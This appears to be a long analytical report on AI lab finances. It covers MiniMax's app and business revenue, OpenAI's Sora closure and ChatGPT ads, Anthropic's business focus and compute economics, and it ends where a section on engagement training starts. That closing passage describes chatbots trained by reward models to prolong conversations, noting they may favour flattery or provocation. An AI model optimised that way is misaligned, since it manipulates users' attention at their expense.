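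Companies that borrow to build data centers were in trouble before the worst of the fall in share prices. *Global Venture Funding Hit $698B Through Q3 as Deal Count Fell 23%* (Dominguez, 2026) summarised a report that bonds of the cloud company CoreWeave yielded 15%, when its business needed rates closer to 6%. On each billion dollars borrowed, that means $150 million a year in interest instead of $60 million. Firmus, another data center builder, had withdrawn its planned listing. The fall in share prices did not start these problems, which the report attributed to rising interest rates, but it makes it harder for the same companies to raise money by selling stock.

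Neolabs depend on these markets less directly, because they have mostly sold shares to private investors and don't owe interest on the money. But corporate investors joined rounds worth about two thirds of all venture money in the second quarter of 2026, by KPMG's count, and a chipmaker or cloud company whose own shares have fallen may invest less. Discovery Loop was still offered more money than it accepted, though it had been raising since around August, so some of its investors may have decided before share prices fell. Neolabs that raised money in 2025 and 2026 will face a harder test when they need their next round.

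### Why a lab chose its product

Funding data can't establish whether money shaped what a lab sells. Thinking Machines may have launched Tinker because investors wanted revenue or because its founders had always planned to sell tools to developers, and the record of its seed round would be the same either way. A lab that raises a billion dollars and builds no consumer app might not have built one with less money either.

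Databases also record completed rounds, so they may miss a lab that changes course after investors turn it down. Poolside's failed round is known from its letter to shareholders. Similar letters, board papers and investors' terms could show whether a lab turned to a product after a round fell through.

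## Can a consumer app pay for training large models?

A lab that can't raise another round has to pay for research from its product revenue. MiniMax, a Chinese lab, is a good test of whether a consumer app can cover that cost, because it trains its own models, runs a companion app and publishes its accounts. So far its apps have paid for very little of its research, and in the first half of 2026 most of its revenue came from businesses and developers.

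### What each user leaves over

Suppose an app has M monthly users. A share s of them pay an average of T a month, advertising brings in an average of A per user, and serving a user costs an average of C, most of it for inference. Each month the app leaves

M × (sT + A − C)

for marketing, salaries and training.

A hypothetical app with 20 million monthly users, 5% of whom pay $10 a month, would collect an average of 50 cents per user each month. If ads add 10 cents and serving costs 30 cents, the app would have 30 cents left per user each month, or $72 million a year in total. Poleg's chart implies that a record training run costs $400 million, which would take the app five and a half years to cover, even if the company spent nothing on marketing or staff. Paying for one such run every year would require about 111 million users.

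The result is very sensitive to the share of users who pay. If 3% paid instead of 5%, the app would have 10 cents left per user instead of 30, a third as much to spend.

### Why heavy users cost more

On older social apps, users make most of the content, and the company stores and distributes it. Another hour of scrolling costs the company very little and gives it more chances to show ads. A chatbot, however, has to generate every reply on expensive chips. 虎嗅网's *不等超级应用了，MiniMax改卖Token* (2026), a Chinese article on MiniMax's results, draws a similar contrast with ordinary business software, whose compute costs don't rise with use in the same way.

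Suppose everyone in the example starts using the app twice as much. The cost of serving each user rises from 30 cents to 60. Ad income might double to 20 cents, but subscribers on a flat fee still pay the same, so the company has 10 cents left per user instead of 30. If serving a user had cost only one cent, as it might on a social app, doubling usage would have raised the amount left from 59 cents to 68.

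Later replies in a long conversation tend to cost more than the first ones because the model has to process what came earlier, although storing some of the earlier calculations avoids part of this work.

When ads earn less than inference costs, the company can limit free messages, switch heavy users to a smaller model or charge for extra use. But heavy users may be the most likely to subscribe, so driving them away could cost more than it saves.

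### MiniMax's apps

MiniMax's companion app is called Xingye in China and Talkie elsewhere. Hailuo, its other main consumer product, makes images and videos from a user's description. The company also offers a general assistant and an audio tool, and it sells access to its models to businesses and developers through its Open Platform.

The table uses figures from MiniMax's draft prospectus for its Hong Kong listing. Gross margin is the share of revenue left after the cost of serving customers, which for MiniMax is mostly inference.

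| | 2023 | 2024 | January–September 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Talkie/Xingye revenue | $0.8 million | $19.5 million | $18.8 million |
| Hailuo revenue | None | $2.3 million | $17.5 million |
| Revenue from other apps | None | None | $1.8 million |
| Business and developer revenue | $2.7 million | $8.7 million | $15.4 million |
| Monthly users, Talkie/Xingye | 2.9 million | 14.7 million | 20.1 million |
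| Monthly users, Hailuo | None | 2.2 million | 5.6 million |
| Paying users, Talkie/Xingye | 120,000 | 586,000 | 1.39 million |
| Paying users, Hailuo | None | 65,000 | 311,000 |
| Gross margin, all apps | −380.2% | −8.1% | 4.7% |
| Gross margin, business and developers | 75.1% | 63.2% | 69.4% |
| Training compute | $47.2 million | $140.6 million | $142.4 million |
| All research and development | $70.0 million | $189.0 million | $180.3 million |

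Talkie is an engagement product. Advertising supplied 75% of its revenue in 2024 and 60% in the first nine months of 2025, and MiniMax earns most of that ad revenue when a user views or clicks on an ad. Hailuo is closer to a tool, because it makes money from subscriptions and credits and its users want a finished video.

MiniMax's apps supplied 71.1% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2025, but Talkie, its engagement product, supplied only 35.1%, down from 63.7% in 2024. Hailuo's share grew from 7.7% to 32.6%. MiniMax was therefore already relying less on Talkie before business customers overtook the apps as a source of revenue.

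Talkie had more than four times as many paying users as Hailuo, but MiniMax reported that they spent an average of $5 each over the nine months, compared with $56 for Hailuo's. Talkie's paying users equaled about 7% of its monthly users. MiniMax counts anyone who paid at least once during the nine months, so the share who paid in any one month was probably lower.

Including ads, Talkie earned about 10 cents a month per monthly user, and Hailuo about 34 cents. Talkie's audience was 62% larger than in the same months of 2024, but its ad revenue was only 13% higher, so ad revenue per user fell by about 30%. The new users may have lived in countries where ads sell for less, or MiniMax may have shown them fewer ads.

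### What the apps left for training

MiniMax reports the cost of serving its apps as a single figure. In the first nine months of 2025, the apps earned about 15.3 cents a month per monthly user and cost about 14.6 cents to serve, leaving 0.7 cents. The cost per user was 9.6 cents in 2023 and 10.3 cents in 2024. It rose even though MiniMax reported more efficient inference, probably because more people were making videos, which take far more computing than text.

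Over the nine months, MiniMax's apps earned $1.8 million after the cost of serving users, about 1% of what the company spent on research and development. At the same margin per user, it would have needed roughly 2.8 billion monthly users to cover that spending. With its actual 27.6 million, it would have needed a margin of 73 cents per user per month, nearly five times the average revenue per user.

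These figures leave out marketing. MiniMax spent $36.2 million on promotion in the same nine months, mainly to win users for its apps, and the apps had to cover that expense before they could contribute anything to training. In 2024 it spent $84.9 million on promotion, equal to 60% of its spending on training compute, which left less of investors' money for research.

The company has since relied less on paid marketing. Promotion cost about 81 cents per new app user in 2024 and 37 cents in the first nine months of 2025. But the company keeps only 0.7 cents a month from an average user, who would have to stay for more than four years to repay 37 cents. Most users probably stop using the apps much sooner, since the apps gained 97 million new users in nine months but averaged fewer than 28 million active users.

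Business customers were far more profitable than app users. MiniMax's business side made $10.7 million in gross profit (revenue minus serving costs) during the nine months, or about $4,300 for each of the roughly 2,500 customers that spent at least $50 on its models. The apps made about one dollar per paying user. They brought in 71% of revenue but only 14% of gross profit.

MiniMax sold much the same technology through consumer apps and to businesses and developers, which makes the comparison useful. Most businesses and developers pay for the tokens they use, so selling to them doesn't require MiniMax to serve millions of people who pay nothing.

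### The shift to businesses and developers

In the first half of 2026, businesses and developers overtook apps as MiniMax's main source of revenue. According to the company's *Interim Results Announcement for the Six Months Ended June 30, 2026* (2026), revenue from businesses and developers grew eightfold from a year earlier to $73.9 million, or 63.4% of the total. App revenue doubled to $42.6 million, but its share of the total fell from 69.7% to 36.6%. The interim results don't break down app revenue between Talkie and Hailuo.

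Some of the $73.9 million came from individuals. MiniMax attributes the growth partly to paying individual users and to its Token Plan. But people who buy model access are usually paying to get work done, so MiniMax does rely less on engagement income than before, even if individuals still account for more of its revenue than the figures suggest.

On the results call, chief executive Yan Junjie told investors that annualized revenue had passed $800 million in August. 第一财经's *上半年收入超去年全年，MiniMax创始人：下一阶段拼速度和决策* (2026) reports that about 80% of this came from businesses and developers, up from about 30% a year earlier. That implies about $640 million from businesses and developers and $160 million from consumers.

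The August figure warrants some caution. MiniMax's revenue grew 81.8% from the first quarter to the second, which puts second-quarter revenue at about $75 million, or $300 million annualized. To reach the August figure, sales would have had to more than double within a couple of months. That is possible for a company growing so fast, but one strong month doesn't guarantee a year of similar sales.

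Consumer apps were a hard business for MiniMax, according to 虎嗅网, because competition was fierce, users could easily switch, and the AI "super-app" the industry had hoped for never appeared. Meanwhile, companies began giving AI agents longer jobs, which the agents split into many requests. Token use on MiniMax's platform in July was 20 times the January level.

MiniMax has a large companion app, but it found a better opportunity in selling to businesses. Its revenue shifted toward them in a year when its research spending more than doubled, which counts against the idea that rising compute costs push labs toward engagement products. Its apps also don't seem to have started as a response to a shortage of money, since MiniMax says it has built products around its models from the beginning.

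### How much research the apps could fund in 2026

MiniMax spent $296.9 million on research and development in the first half of 2026, against total revenue of $116.6 million. Its gross margin across the company was 17.9%. If the apps earned that average margin, their contribution was

$42.6 million × 0.179 = $7.6 million

This is 2.6% of research spending. The assumption is probably generous, because the apps had lower margins than the company average in every earlier period for which MiniMax reported them separately. At the 4.7% margin from the first nine months of 2025, they would have left $2.0 million, or 0.7% of research spending.

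Cheaper inference alone wouldn't have let MiniMax's apps pay for its research. Even if serving the apps had cost nothing, their revenue would have covered only 14% of research costs. MiniMax would also have needed many more users or much more revenue from each one.

Sales to businesses didn't cover the cost of research either. The whole company's gross profit was $20.8 million, about 7% of what it spent on research. The margin on business sales must have fallen sharply, unless the apps had started losing a great deal of money. If the business side had kept its earlier margin of 69.4%, it would have made a gross profit of $51 million, and the apps would have had to lose about $30 million to bring the total down to $20.8 million. If the apps instead kept their 4.7% margin, the business side's margin was about 25%.

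MiniMax presents the 17.9% margin as an improvement over 12.1% in the first half of 2025. But MiniMax's *Annual Report 2025* gives a full-year margin of 25.4%, which implies about 34% for the second half. The margin fell by nearly half over the next six months, when businesses and developers became the company's main customers.

Lower prices are a likely reason. Monthly revenue rose fivefold, from an average of about $14 million in the first quarter to the roughly $67 million implied by the August figure, while token use had risen twentyfold by July. This suggests MiniMax was earning much less per token, though the comparison is rough because the months don't match and the revenue includes the apps. Selling to businesses may therefore have looked more profitable when MiniMax had 2,500 sizeable customers than after the business grew.

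Yan hopes to improve margins with MiniMax's next model, M3.1, which should cost about a third as much to run as M3 did at launch. MiniMax plans to pass on some of the saving by cutting prices to attract more use. If prices also fell by two-thirds, it would have to sell three times as many tokens to earn the same gross profit. The saving would help pay for research only if prices fell by less than costs, or if use more than tripled.

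### Investors paid instead

MiniMax has funded its research mostly with investors' money. It listed in Hong Kong on January 9, 2026, and by early March its shares had risen more than 230%, as CnTechPost's *MiniMax reports 159% revenue surge in 1st post-IPO earnings* (2026) notes. In July, MiniMax raised about HK$15.9 billion ($2.0 billion) after costs by selling new shares and convertible bonds, which are loans that lenders can exchange for shares. This would cover more than three years of research at its spending rate in the first half of 2026.

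That money may not last so long. Research spending has been growing quickly, and the HK$6.5 billion of bonds come due in 2027. Holders can convert them into shares at an initial price of HK$335 each, 25% above what MiniMax charged for its new shares that month. If the share price stays below HK$335, holders will probably want cash, and MiniMax would have to repay about $830 million.

The apps may have helped MiniMax raise money even though they earned so little. Hong Kong's listing rules count a specialist technology company as commercial only if it has at least HK$250 million in revenue, about $32 million. MiniMax passed that threshold in 2025 with revenue of $79.0 million, but it would have fallen short without its apps, since only $26.0 million came from businesses and developers. The apps' millions of users may also have persuaded investors that people wanted what the company was making.

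A consumer app can support training indirectly by making a lab easier to fund. But this works only while investors value growth more than profit. It also gives a lab a reason to pursue users who bring in little more revenue than they cost to serve.

### Would a larger audience or a different customer help?

MiniMax isn't a typical frontier lab. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic spent about 15 times as much on research compute as MiniMax did on all its research and development. An app that couldn't pay for MiniMax's research would contribute almost nothing to a leading lab's. But MiniMax's results don't rule out funding frontier training with a consumer product, because ChatGPT's subscriptions and advertising draw on a far larger audience.

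Selling to businesses doesn't remove the need for outside money either. Zhipu, also known as Z.ai, sold to businesses from the start, yet by Denain and Wu's figures it spent about 50% more on research compute than MiniMax. We can't tell from spending alone whether Zhipu's customers paid for a larger share of its research than MiniMax's customers did.

### Instinct's shortage of compute

Instinct is a personal assistant that can order groceries, cancel subscriptions and make phone calls for its users. The Information's *Personal AI App Instinct Faces Compute Crunch* reported that the app had caught on among Silicon Valley insiders and that the startup behind it was looking for more computing power. The company then raised $1 billion in September at a $10 billion valuation, a month after raising $250 million at a quarter of that valuation (Dotson, 2026). This contrasts sharply with the weak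 funding for consumer AI in 2025.

The assistant Instinct is free and has no revenue, according to *Instinct*, a profile by the private-company research firm Sacra. Its users have made nearly $1 billion in transactions through it, about half of them for travel. The company plans to charge a fee on such purchases but hasn't settled on a rate. A 3% fee would bring in $30 million on $1 billion of purchases, so paying for one $400 million training run would take more than $13 billion of purchases, even if serving users cost nothing.

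Instinct's users are likely to be expensive to serve. Besides inference, Sacra lists browser sessions, phone calls, text messages and help with failed tasks among the company's costs. Sacra suggests that margins could improve if the company developed smaller, specialised models. Compute costs could therefore give a popular consumer app a reason to move away from large models instead of funding them.

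A shortage of compute hasn't made Instinct an engagement product either. The company plans to earn a fee on each completed booking, and it would earn the same if the booking took half as long. But many useful tasks, such as watching for calendar conflicts or reminding someone about an unanswered email, don't lead to a purchase, so Instinct would have to pay for them out of the fees it earns on the rest.

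## Do the largest labs move toward consumer engagement or away from it?

In late March 2026, OpenAI announced that it would close Sora, a video app that had topped Apple's download chart the previous autumn. Two days later, it said it would start expanding ads in ChatGPT beyond the United States. High compute costs could explain both the move away from consumer engagement and the move further into it, because a lab short of chips has reason to close a video app, while a lab short of money has reason to sell more ads.

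### Short of money or short of chips

Suppose a lab has already paid for 100 chip-hours a day. Its coding agent brings in $5 per chip-hour, and its feed of AI-generated videos brings in $1. Customers want only 60 chip-hours of coding a day, which leaves 40 spare. Running the video feed on those 40 raises the lab's daily income from $300 to $340 and adds only small costs such as electricity, so a lab that is short of money should run it.

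Now suppose customers want at least 100 hours of coding a day. The lab still takes in $340 if it keeps using 40 of its daily hours for the feed, but would take in $500 if it closed the feed. The feed has as many viewers and earns as much as before, but each hour it uses could now bring in $5 from coding. The feed earns less per hour than this opportunity cost.

At $3 an hour, the lab would rent more chips for coding but not for videos. A product is therefore worth running only if it earns at least as much per chip-hour as the lab could get by using the chips for another product or renting them to another company.

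Real products don't earn the same amount from every hour of chip time. A feed might use some of its chip time for subscribers who pay well and the rest for people making free videos. A lab short of chips would limit the free videos first and close the feed only if the subscribers also brought in too little. Research is harder to compare with products because chips that train the next model earn nothing this year but might earn a great deal later.

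A lab short of money also has reasons to keep a mass audience that brings in little revenue per chip-hour. It can start selling ads or subscriptions to existing users within months, and a large audience may help it raise money, as MiniMax's probably did.

### Sora and the chip shortage

OpenAI's Sora began as a model that makes videos from written descriptions. In September 2025, the company launched a separate Sora app that let people insert themselves into short videos. OpenAI hoped to build a social network around sharing them, and the app reached a million downloads faster than ChatGPT had, according to Axios' *OpenAI to discontinue Sora video app*. The app was designed like an engagement product, and people used it for entertainment, but OpenAI hadn't yet found a way to earn much from it.

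The chips that generate Sora's videos (GPUs) ran short within a few months. At the end of 2025, OpenAI limited free users to six videos a day. TechFinitive's *So long, Sora* quotes a post by Bill Peebles, the head of Sora, saying "our GPUs are melting". We would expect this from the example, since free videos are probably the least valuable use of the chips.

The app's popularity didn't last either. Downloads had fallen 45% by January, according to a TechCrunch figure that Axios cited. The app fell from first place on the App Store's free chart in October to 126th, according to eMarketer's *OpenAI to discontinue Sora app as Disney exits partnership*.

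### Advertising in ChatGPT

On January 16, 2026, OpenAI announced that it would test ads on ChatGPT's free tier and on Go, its $8-a-month subscription. The ads would appear below an answer when a product was relevant to the conversation. OpenAI ruled out showing them to users it believed were under 18, or near conversations about health, mental health or politics. More expensive subscriptions would have no ads.

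The ad business grew quickly. OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026) put annualized ad revenue at $1 billion by the end of August, less than 200 days after launch, with ads available in over 40 countries. EconoTimes' *Sarah Friar Says ChatGPT Ads Reached $3 Billion Annualized Run Rate* (2026) reports that in early December Friar put it at $3 billion after Cyber Monday, up from $2 billion before the holidays. The $2 billion figure is probably a better guide to a normal month, since Cyber Monday is a big day for online shopping.

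ChatGPT had 1.2 billion weekly users in December, 100 million of them paying subscribers (凤凰网, *OpenAI筹备IPO*, 2026). Spread over the other 1.1 billion, $2 billion a year in ad revenue comes to about 15 cents each per month. That is close to what MiniMax's apps earned per monthly user from all sources, though the comparison is rough because ads haven't reached every country and some Go subscribers also see them. But ChatGPT's audience is much larger, so its ad revenue would pay for five training runs a year at $400 million each.

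Of the facts about OpenAI, its ads and mass free use best fit the claim. OpenAI has very high compute costs and found a way to earn money from people who weren't paying, and it says that ads help keep the free tier available. But if the claim is right, labs that leave the frontier should also sell attention more often than labs that stay, and OpenAI sells ads while staying at the frontier.

It is also unclear how much OpenAI gains when people spend longer in ChatGPT. In most of its ad campaigns, advertisers now either pay per click or aim for an outcome such as a purchase. Someone who spends five minutes choosing a tent may therefore be worth more to OpenAI than someone who spends three hours talking about a breakup, especially because the company keeps ads away from conversations about mental health.

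ChatGPT's ads make money more like a search engine's than a video feed's. If people shopping for a tent chose one in half the time, OpenAI would probably lose little ad revenue. It does gain if people bring more of their decisions to ChatGPT. It also gains from knowing them better, because in some countries it can use a person's wider ChatGPT history to choose an ad. OpenAI therefore has reasons to want a large and loyal audience, but less reason than a companion app to prolong a conversation.

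### The plan for adult content

In October 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced that ChatGPT would allow erotica for adults who verified their age. This would have made ChatGPT more like a companion app. TechFinitive reported that OpenAI had paused the plan by the time it closed Sora.

The pause is weak evidence that OpenAI was short of chips. Text takes far less computing than video, and the company had other reasons for caution. Axios' *OpenAI pivots from consumer hype to business reality* notes that families had sued OpenAI, saying that relatives had harmed themselves after long conversations with ChatGPT, and that parents had accused it of failing to protect teenagers. The risk of more lawsuits might have stopped the plan even if OpenAI had had chips to spare.

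### Why OpenAI closed Sora

In mid-March 2026, Fidji Simo, who ran OpenAI's applications, told staff that "we cannot miss this moment because we are distracted by side quests". Simo wanted them to concentrate on productivity, particularly coding and products for businesses. The following week, OpenAI announced that it would shut down the Sora app, website and API. It also dropped its plans for video in ChatGPT, and gave up handling purchases there to focus on helping people browse products.

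In explaining the closure to TechFinitive, OpenAI mentioned growing demand for compute and the need to focus, and said that Sora's researchers would work on simulating the physical world to help train robots. Axios reported that Sora had been using a significant amount of compute while every frontier lab was short of it.

Closing the app also meant giving up a $1 billion investment from Disney. Disney had agreed to invest in OpenAI and license more than 200 characters for Sora videos, but the deal ended before any money changed hands. A lab mainly short of cash would have had a good reason to keep Sora going longer, though even such a lab might have let the money go, since $1 billion is only about eight days of the cash that OpenAI later expected to burn in 2026.

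Other explanations are plausible. The app was losing users, and celebrities' estates had complained about deepfakes. OpenAI was also preparing to sell shares to the public, and closing Sora removed a source of copyright disputes. Without figures for Sora's revenue and chip use, we can't tell how much each reason mattered. Still, OpenAI was already rationing videos at the end of 2025, so the shortage began before the company cited it in March. OpenAI also closed the API, whose customers paid for what they used, which suggests that even paid video didn't justify the chips it needed.

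When compute became scarce, OpenAI closed a consumer product built to hold users' attention so it could work on software for businesses. This is the clearest case against the claim that compute costs push labs toward consumer engagement.

Two days later, OpenAI decided to take ads abroad, as recorded in *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026). A lab trying to earn more per chip-hour could sensibly make both decisions. People were already using ChatGPT for free, and adding an ad below an answer takes little extra computing, so ads raise the income from chips that OpenAI was going to use anyway, whereas Sora needed chips of its own.

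### Revenue replaces user growth

On December 3, 2026, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told staff in a memo that the company's main measure would now be "time-discounted revenue" instead of weekly users. Bloomberg obtained the memo, and *OpenAI makes revenue its 'north star' ahead of its planned IPO* (Constantin, 2026) summarised Bloomberg's report. Brockman called weekly users a proxy that "require[s] a second step to turn into revenue", and asked staff to consider how a project would affect revenue before starting it.

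Time-discounted revenue is what future revenue is worth today. If the discount rate is r a year, revenue of R that arrives in t years counts as

R / (1 + r)^t

At an annual discount rate of 30%, chosen here for illustration, $100 million that arrives in six months is worth $88 million today, and the same sum in two years is worth $59 million. The measure favours quick returns, and Brockman told staff that most projects should look about six months ahead.

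This measure leaves out costs, so it could favour a product that loses money on every sale. But if OpenAI has a fixed number of chips, it pays for them whichever product uses them, and raising total revenue means raising revenue per chip-hour. *OpenAI Has a New North Star, and It's Not More Users* (Yildirim, 2026) reports that Brockman similarly said that the more efficiently OpenAI uses compute, the more of it can go to work that earns money.

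It is unclear from the memo whether OpenAI will rely more on consumers or on businesses. A free user who never clicks on an ad now counts for less, but a project that shows more ads could score well. OpenAI still plans to gain more weekly users, and Brockman expected frontier reasoning models to be the most important source of revenue over the next two years. The company's advertising principles put users' trust and experience ahead of revenue. This doesn't conflict with a memo about business metrics, but it may be harder to apply for a team that has to justify a project by its revenue.

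### OpenAI's need for money

OpenAI was short of both money and chips when the memo went out. The Wall Street Journal reported the same day that the company had ended November with about $50 billion in annualized revenue, nearly 20% below its target. According to Landymore (2026), in *OpenAI's Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth*, revenue had been flat for two months after growing 50% between the second and third quarters. Insiders blamed the poor reception of GPT-6.2. OpenAI had an operating loss of $13.5 billion in its latest reported quarter.

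Yildirim cites a report in The Information that OpenAI expected to burn $45 billion in cash in 2026 and $40 billion in 2027. The Financial Times reported that the company was struggling to close a funding round even after cutting its target from $30 billion to $20 billion. At the 2026 rate, $20 billion would last a little over five months.

A stock market listing could raise more, but OpenAI had postponed its own. The Wall Street Journal reported in May that Friar had privately suggested waiting until 2027 because of missed revenue targets and large spending commitments. In August, Friar told staff that the company would list in 2027, or sooner if growth held up (Dina, 2026, *OpenAI will go public in 2027, or sooner, its CFO says*). Altman gave Fortune a different reason in September, saying that OpenAI wanted to deal with rising safety concerns as a private company. OpenAI did pause some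 training that autumn, so both reasons may be true.

If scarce money pushed labs toward engagement, OpenAI should have felt that push strongly by December. When the Journal asked about the missed target, OpenAI pointed to its fast-growing ad business, but also to cybersecurity and to its sales to businesses, whose annualized revenue had doubled in the third quarter. The shortfall was about $12 billion a year, four to six times the size of the ad business, so ads alone were unlikely to close it soon.

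### Anthropic's business customers

Anthropic gets far more of its revenue from businesses. In the first half of 2026 it took in $16.3 billion, 80% of it from customers who pay for what they use and 20% from subscriptions. 华尔街见闻's *看了招股书，我终于知道为什么Anthropic不在乎用户了*, a Chinese analysis of the company's listing documents, notes that the 20% includes business subscriptions, so individual plans must bring in less than that. Nearly half of Anthropic's revenue came through the marketplaces of Amazon, Google and Microsoft.

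Coding explains much of this. *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts cost per task 40%, Anthropic IPO filing says* (Rijo, 2026) also reports that business users who don't use Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, spent an average of less than $75 a month in the third quarter. The top 5% of those who do use it spent about 20 times as much, or up to $1,500 a month. They also use many more chips, so the gap in revenue per chip-hour must be smaller. Still, one heavy user who pays for every token can bring in as much as about 10,000 ChatGPT users who see ads, at 15 cents a month each.

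Anthropic gives away some use of Claude too, but it records the cost of that compute under sales and marketing. The company told investors that free access is largely meant to build awareness and habits among knowledge workers, who might then persuade their employers to buy. Free users can therefore support a business that doesn't sell attention.

Anthropic's advertising policy fits this. In *Claude is a space to think*, the company promised to keep Claude free of ads and its answers free of sponsored influence, and to explain its reasons if it ever had to reconsider. Anthropic gives up less ad revenue with this promise than OpenAI would, because Claude has fewer users. MediaPost's *Anthropic Files Draft IPO Registration* cites a forecast that 5.4% of US internet users would use Claude in 2026, compared with 36.6% for ChatGPT.

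Anthropic's annualized revenue reached about $81 billion on October 31, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026). This isn't directly comparable with OpenAI's $50 billion because the companies count sales through cloud companies differently. Anthropic counts the full price the customer pays as revenue and the cloud company's cut as an expense, while OpenAI counts only its own share of some of these sales. Counted Anthropic's way, OpenAI's figure would be about $70 billion, as Mills (2026) explains in *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported*.

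| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Annualized revenue, as the company counts it | $50 billion (November) | $81 billion (October) |
| Annualized revenue, counted in Anthropic's way | About $70 billion (September) | $81 billion (October) |
| Operating loss, latest reported quarter | $13.5 billion | $0.6 billion |
| Annualized ad revenue | $2–3 billion | None |
| Forecast share of US internet users, 2026 | 36.6% | 5.4% |

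Anthropic, the company with the much smaller audience, has the higher revenue and the smaller loss. That is strong evidence that a frontier lab doesn't need a mass consumer product to pay for compute. But Anthropic had concentrated on businesses for years and didn't turn away from consumers because chips became scarce, so its success doesn't show what compute costs lead a lab to choose.

### What could push Anthropic toward consumers

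Anthropic's position has weaknesses. Its revenue rose 47% in the third quarter, to $17 billion, but its operating profit of $974 million turned into a loss of $567 million. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* that the company mainly blamed compute bought under short-term commitments, which cost significantly more than under its multi-year contracts. Anthropic probably paid the higher price because it had customers waiting, much like the lab in the example that rents extra chips for coding.

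Lower prices and contract discounts reduced Anthropic's revenue growth by about $600 million between the second and third quarters. Anthropic warned in the filing that growth may slow (Ehsan, 2026, *Anthropic Says Its Revenue Run Rate Jumped to an $81 Billion Run*). Some business customers are looking for savings. In Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026), Matt Rogers, who runs Mill, called the risk of businesses switching to cheaper models "existential".

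Anthropic has signed about $901 billion in purchase commitments and leases, nearly all for compute and related infrastructure, and expects to incur half of that by the end of 2030. If business demand fell short, it would have to pay for chips it couldn't fully use. The opportunity cost of a chip-hour would drop, and a consumer product that earned a little would be more attractive than leaving the chips idle. High compute costs could then push a lab toward engagement, but only once it had too many chips. OpenAI could face this situation sooner, since its commitments are still growing but its revenue is not.

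### Meta and xAI already had an audience

Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, and xAI, which shares an owner with the social network X, both sell consumer AI alongside established platforms. Meta lets people create and talk with AI characters. In September 2025 it launched Vibes, a feed of short AI-generated videos, a few days before OpenAI released the Sora app. xAI added companion characters to its chatbot Grok in July 2025, including a flirtatious anime character called Ani.

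A shortage of money doesn't explain Meta's products well, because Meta was already very profitable and its business already depended on holding people's attention. Meta can also sell ads around AI-generated videos with its existing sales force and software, so the same kind of feed may earn it more per chip-hour than it earned OpenAI. A shortage of money is a more plausible explanation for xAI, which has spent far more than it earns, but Grok already had an audience on X.

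But Meta has also promised everyone a "personal superintelligence". Mark Zuckerberg, its chief executive, wrote in July 2025 that it would help people reach their own goals. An agent that books a trip and then doesn't try to hold its user's attention would be an engagement product only if Meta paid for it with ads whose revenue depends on how much people use it.

Both companies have started selling compute. Matsuoka reports that xAI, by then part of SpaceX, leased its entire Colossus 1 data center to Anthropic for about $1.25 billion a month, and signed further leases with Google and the startup Reflection AI. Meta was setting up a similar business, called Meta Compute, while planning to spend $125–145 billion on infrastructure and other capital projects in 2026.

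The Anthropic lease gives a real price for the opportunity cost of compute. Colossus 1 has over 200,000 AI chips, so $1.25 billion a month comes to at most about $8.50 per chip-hour, including power and the rest of the data center. For comparison, MiniMax's apps brought in about $1.05 per dollar of serving costs in 2025. If the company paid $3 per chip-hour, the top of the range that Denain and Wu assumed, each hour brought in little more than $3. The chips and dates differ, so the comparison is rough, but a companion app like MiniMax's would have to earn much more per chip-hour to be a better use of Colossus 1 than renting it to Anthropic.

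The lease moved chips from a company with a social network and companion characters to one that sells mainly to businesses and programmers. When labs can rent chips from each other, a lab with coding customers can pay more for the chips than another lab would earn by using them for a consumer product, even though the two labs' products don't compete for users.

### Old chips and small models

Chips are not interchangeable, which weakens this pressure on consumer apps. Matsuoka estimates that a large open-weight model such as GLM-5.2 needs about 750 gigabytes of memory before it handles any requests. That takes roughly ten of Nvidia's older H100 chips but only three of its newer GB300s. The older chips are better suited to models that need less than 100–200 gigabytes, which companion apps can use.

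Old chips are also cheap to keep running. Matsuoka compares chips by the cost of moving data from their memory, since this movement limits how fast a model can generate text. A paid-off H100 costs about 5 cents per petabyte (a million gigabytes), while a new GB300 costs about 17 cents, including its purchase price. A company with many old chips could therefore run a companion app cheaply without taking much computing power away from its best models.

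Even an old chip uses electricity that a new one could use, though, and most data centers have a limited supply. If p is the price customers pay per petabyte, c is the cost, and b is the amount of data a chip moves per watt, the owner should replace the old chip when

b_new × (p − c_new) > b_old × (p − c_old)

c_new includes the price of the new chip, while c_old covers only running costs. Nvidia's Rubin chips move about 2.2 times as much data per watt as the H100, so they can earn a smaller margin on each petabyte and still make more money from the same power supply. Matsuoka calculates that replacing the old chips is worthwhile once p exceeds about 11 cents, if memory prices return to normal. Consumer apps might therefore get cheap chips for a few years, until the chips' owners need the power for something more profitable.

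### Do Meta and xAI still compete at the frontier?

Neither Meta nor xAI has clearly given up on building leading models, although Matsuoka calls them "former AI labs". Meta is keeping the weights of Muse Spark private, which is more typical of a company that hopes to sell a leading model than of one that has stopped trying to build one. xAI led the market on OpenRouter for part of 2025. Leasing out its older data center doesn't mean that it has stopped training, because it also has a larger one, Colossus 2.

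They are better described as frontier-ambitious labs that had fallen behind by late 2026, when Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had the strongest public models. Their consumer products came before their compute sales, so the products can't have been a response to leaving the frontier. If either company stops training frontier models, it will be a useful test of the claim, because it will have a large audience and many chips. The leases suggest that it might rent out the chips instead of using them to hold people's attention.

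## What does training for engagement do to a chatbot and its users?

A company that uses its chips to hold people's attention can train its chatbot for engagement by rewarding replies after which users keep talking or come back later. There is strong evidence that this works and that some companies do it, but much weaker evidence that it harms users.

### How the training works

The company starts by logging conversations, then labels each reply according to what the user did next. It might choose a number k and set

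y = 1 if the user sent at least k more messages, and y = 0 otherwise

If a user sends ten messages and k is 2, the first eight replies get a 1 and the last two get a 0. Nobody has to read the conversation, so the company can label millions of replies very cheaply.

The company then trains a second model, called a reward model, on these labels. This model estimates the probability that y = 1, given the conversation so far and a possible reply. The chatbot can write several replies to each message and send the one with the highest score, a method called best-of-N selection. The company can also use the scores to train the chatbot itself, so that its first attempt tends to score well.

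The label records when a conversation stopped but not why. Someone who got good advice and left to phone a friend looks the same in the data as someone who got bored, so the helpful reply gets a 0. A reply that starts an argument or hints at a secret may get a 1. A thumbs-up measures how much a person liked the reply when they read it, and people may like flattery more than a useful warning. A visit the next day could mean the app helped, or that the user has a habit they would rather break.

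### A small company's experiment

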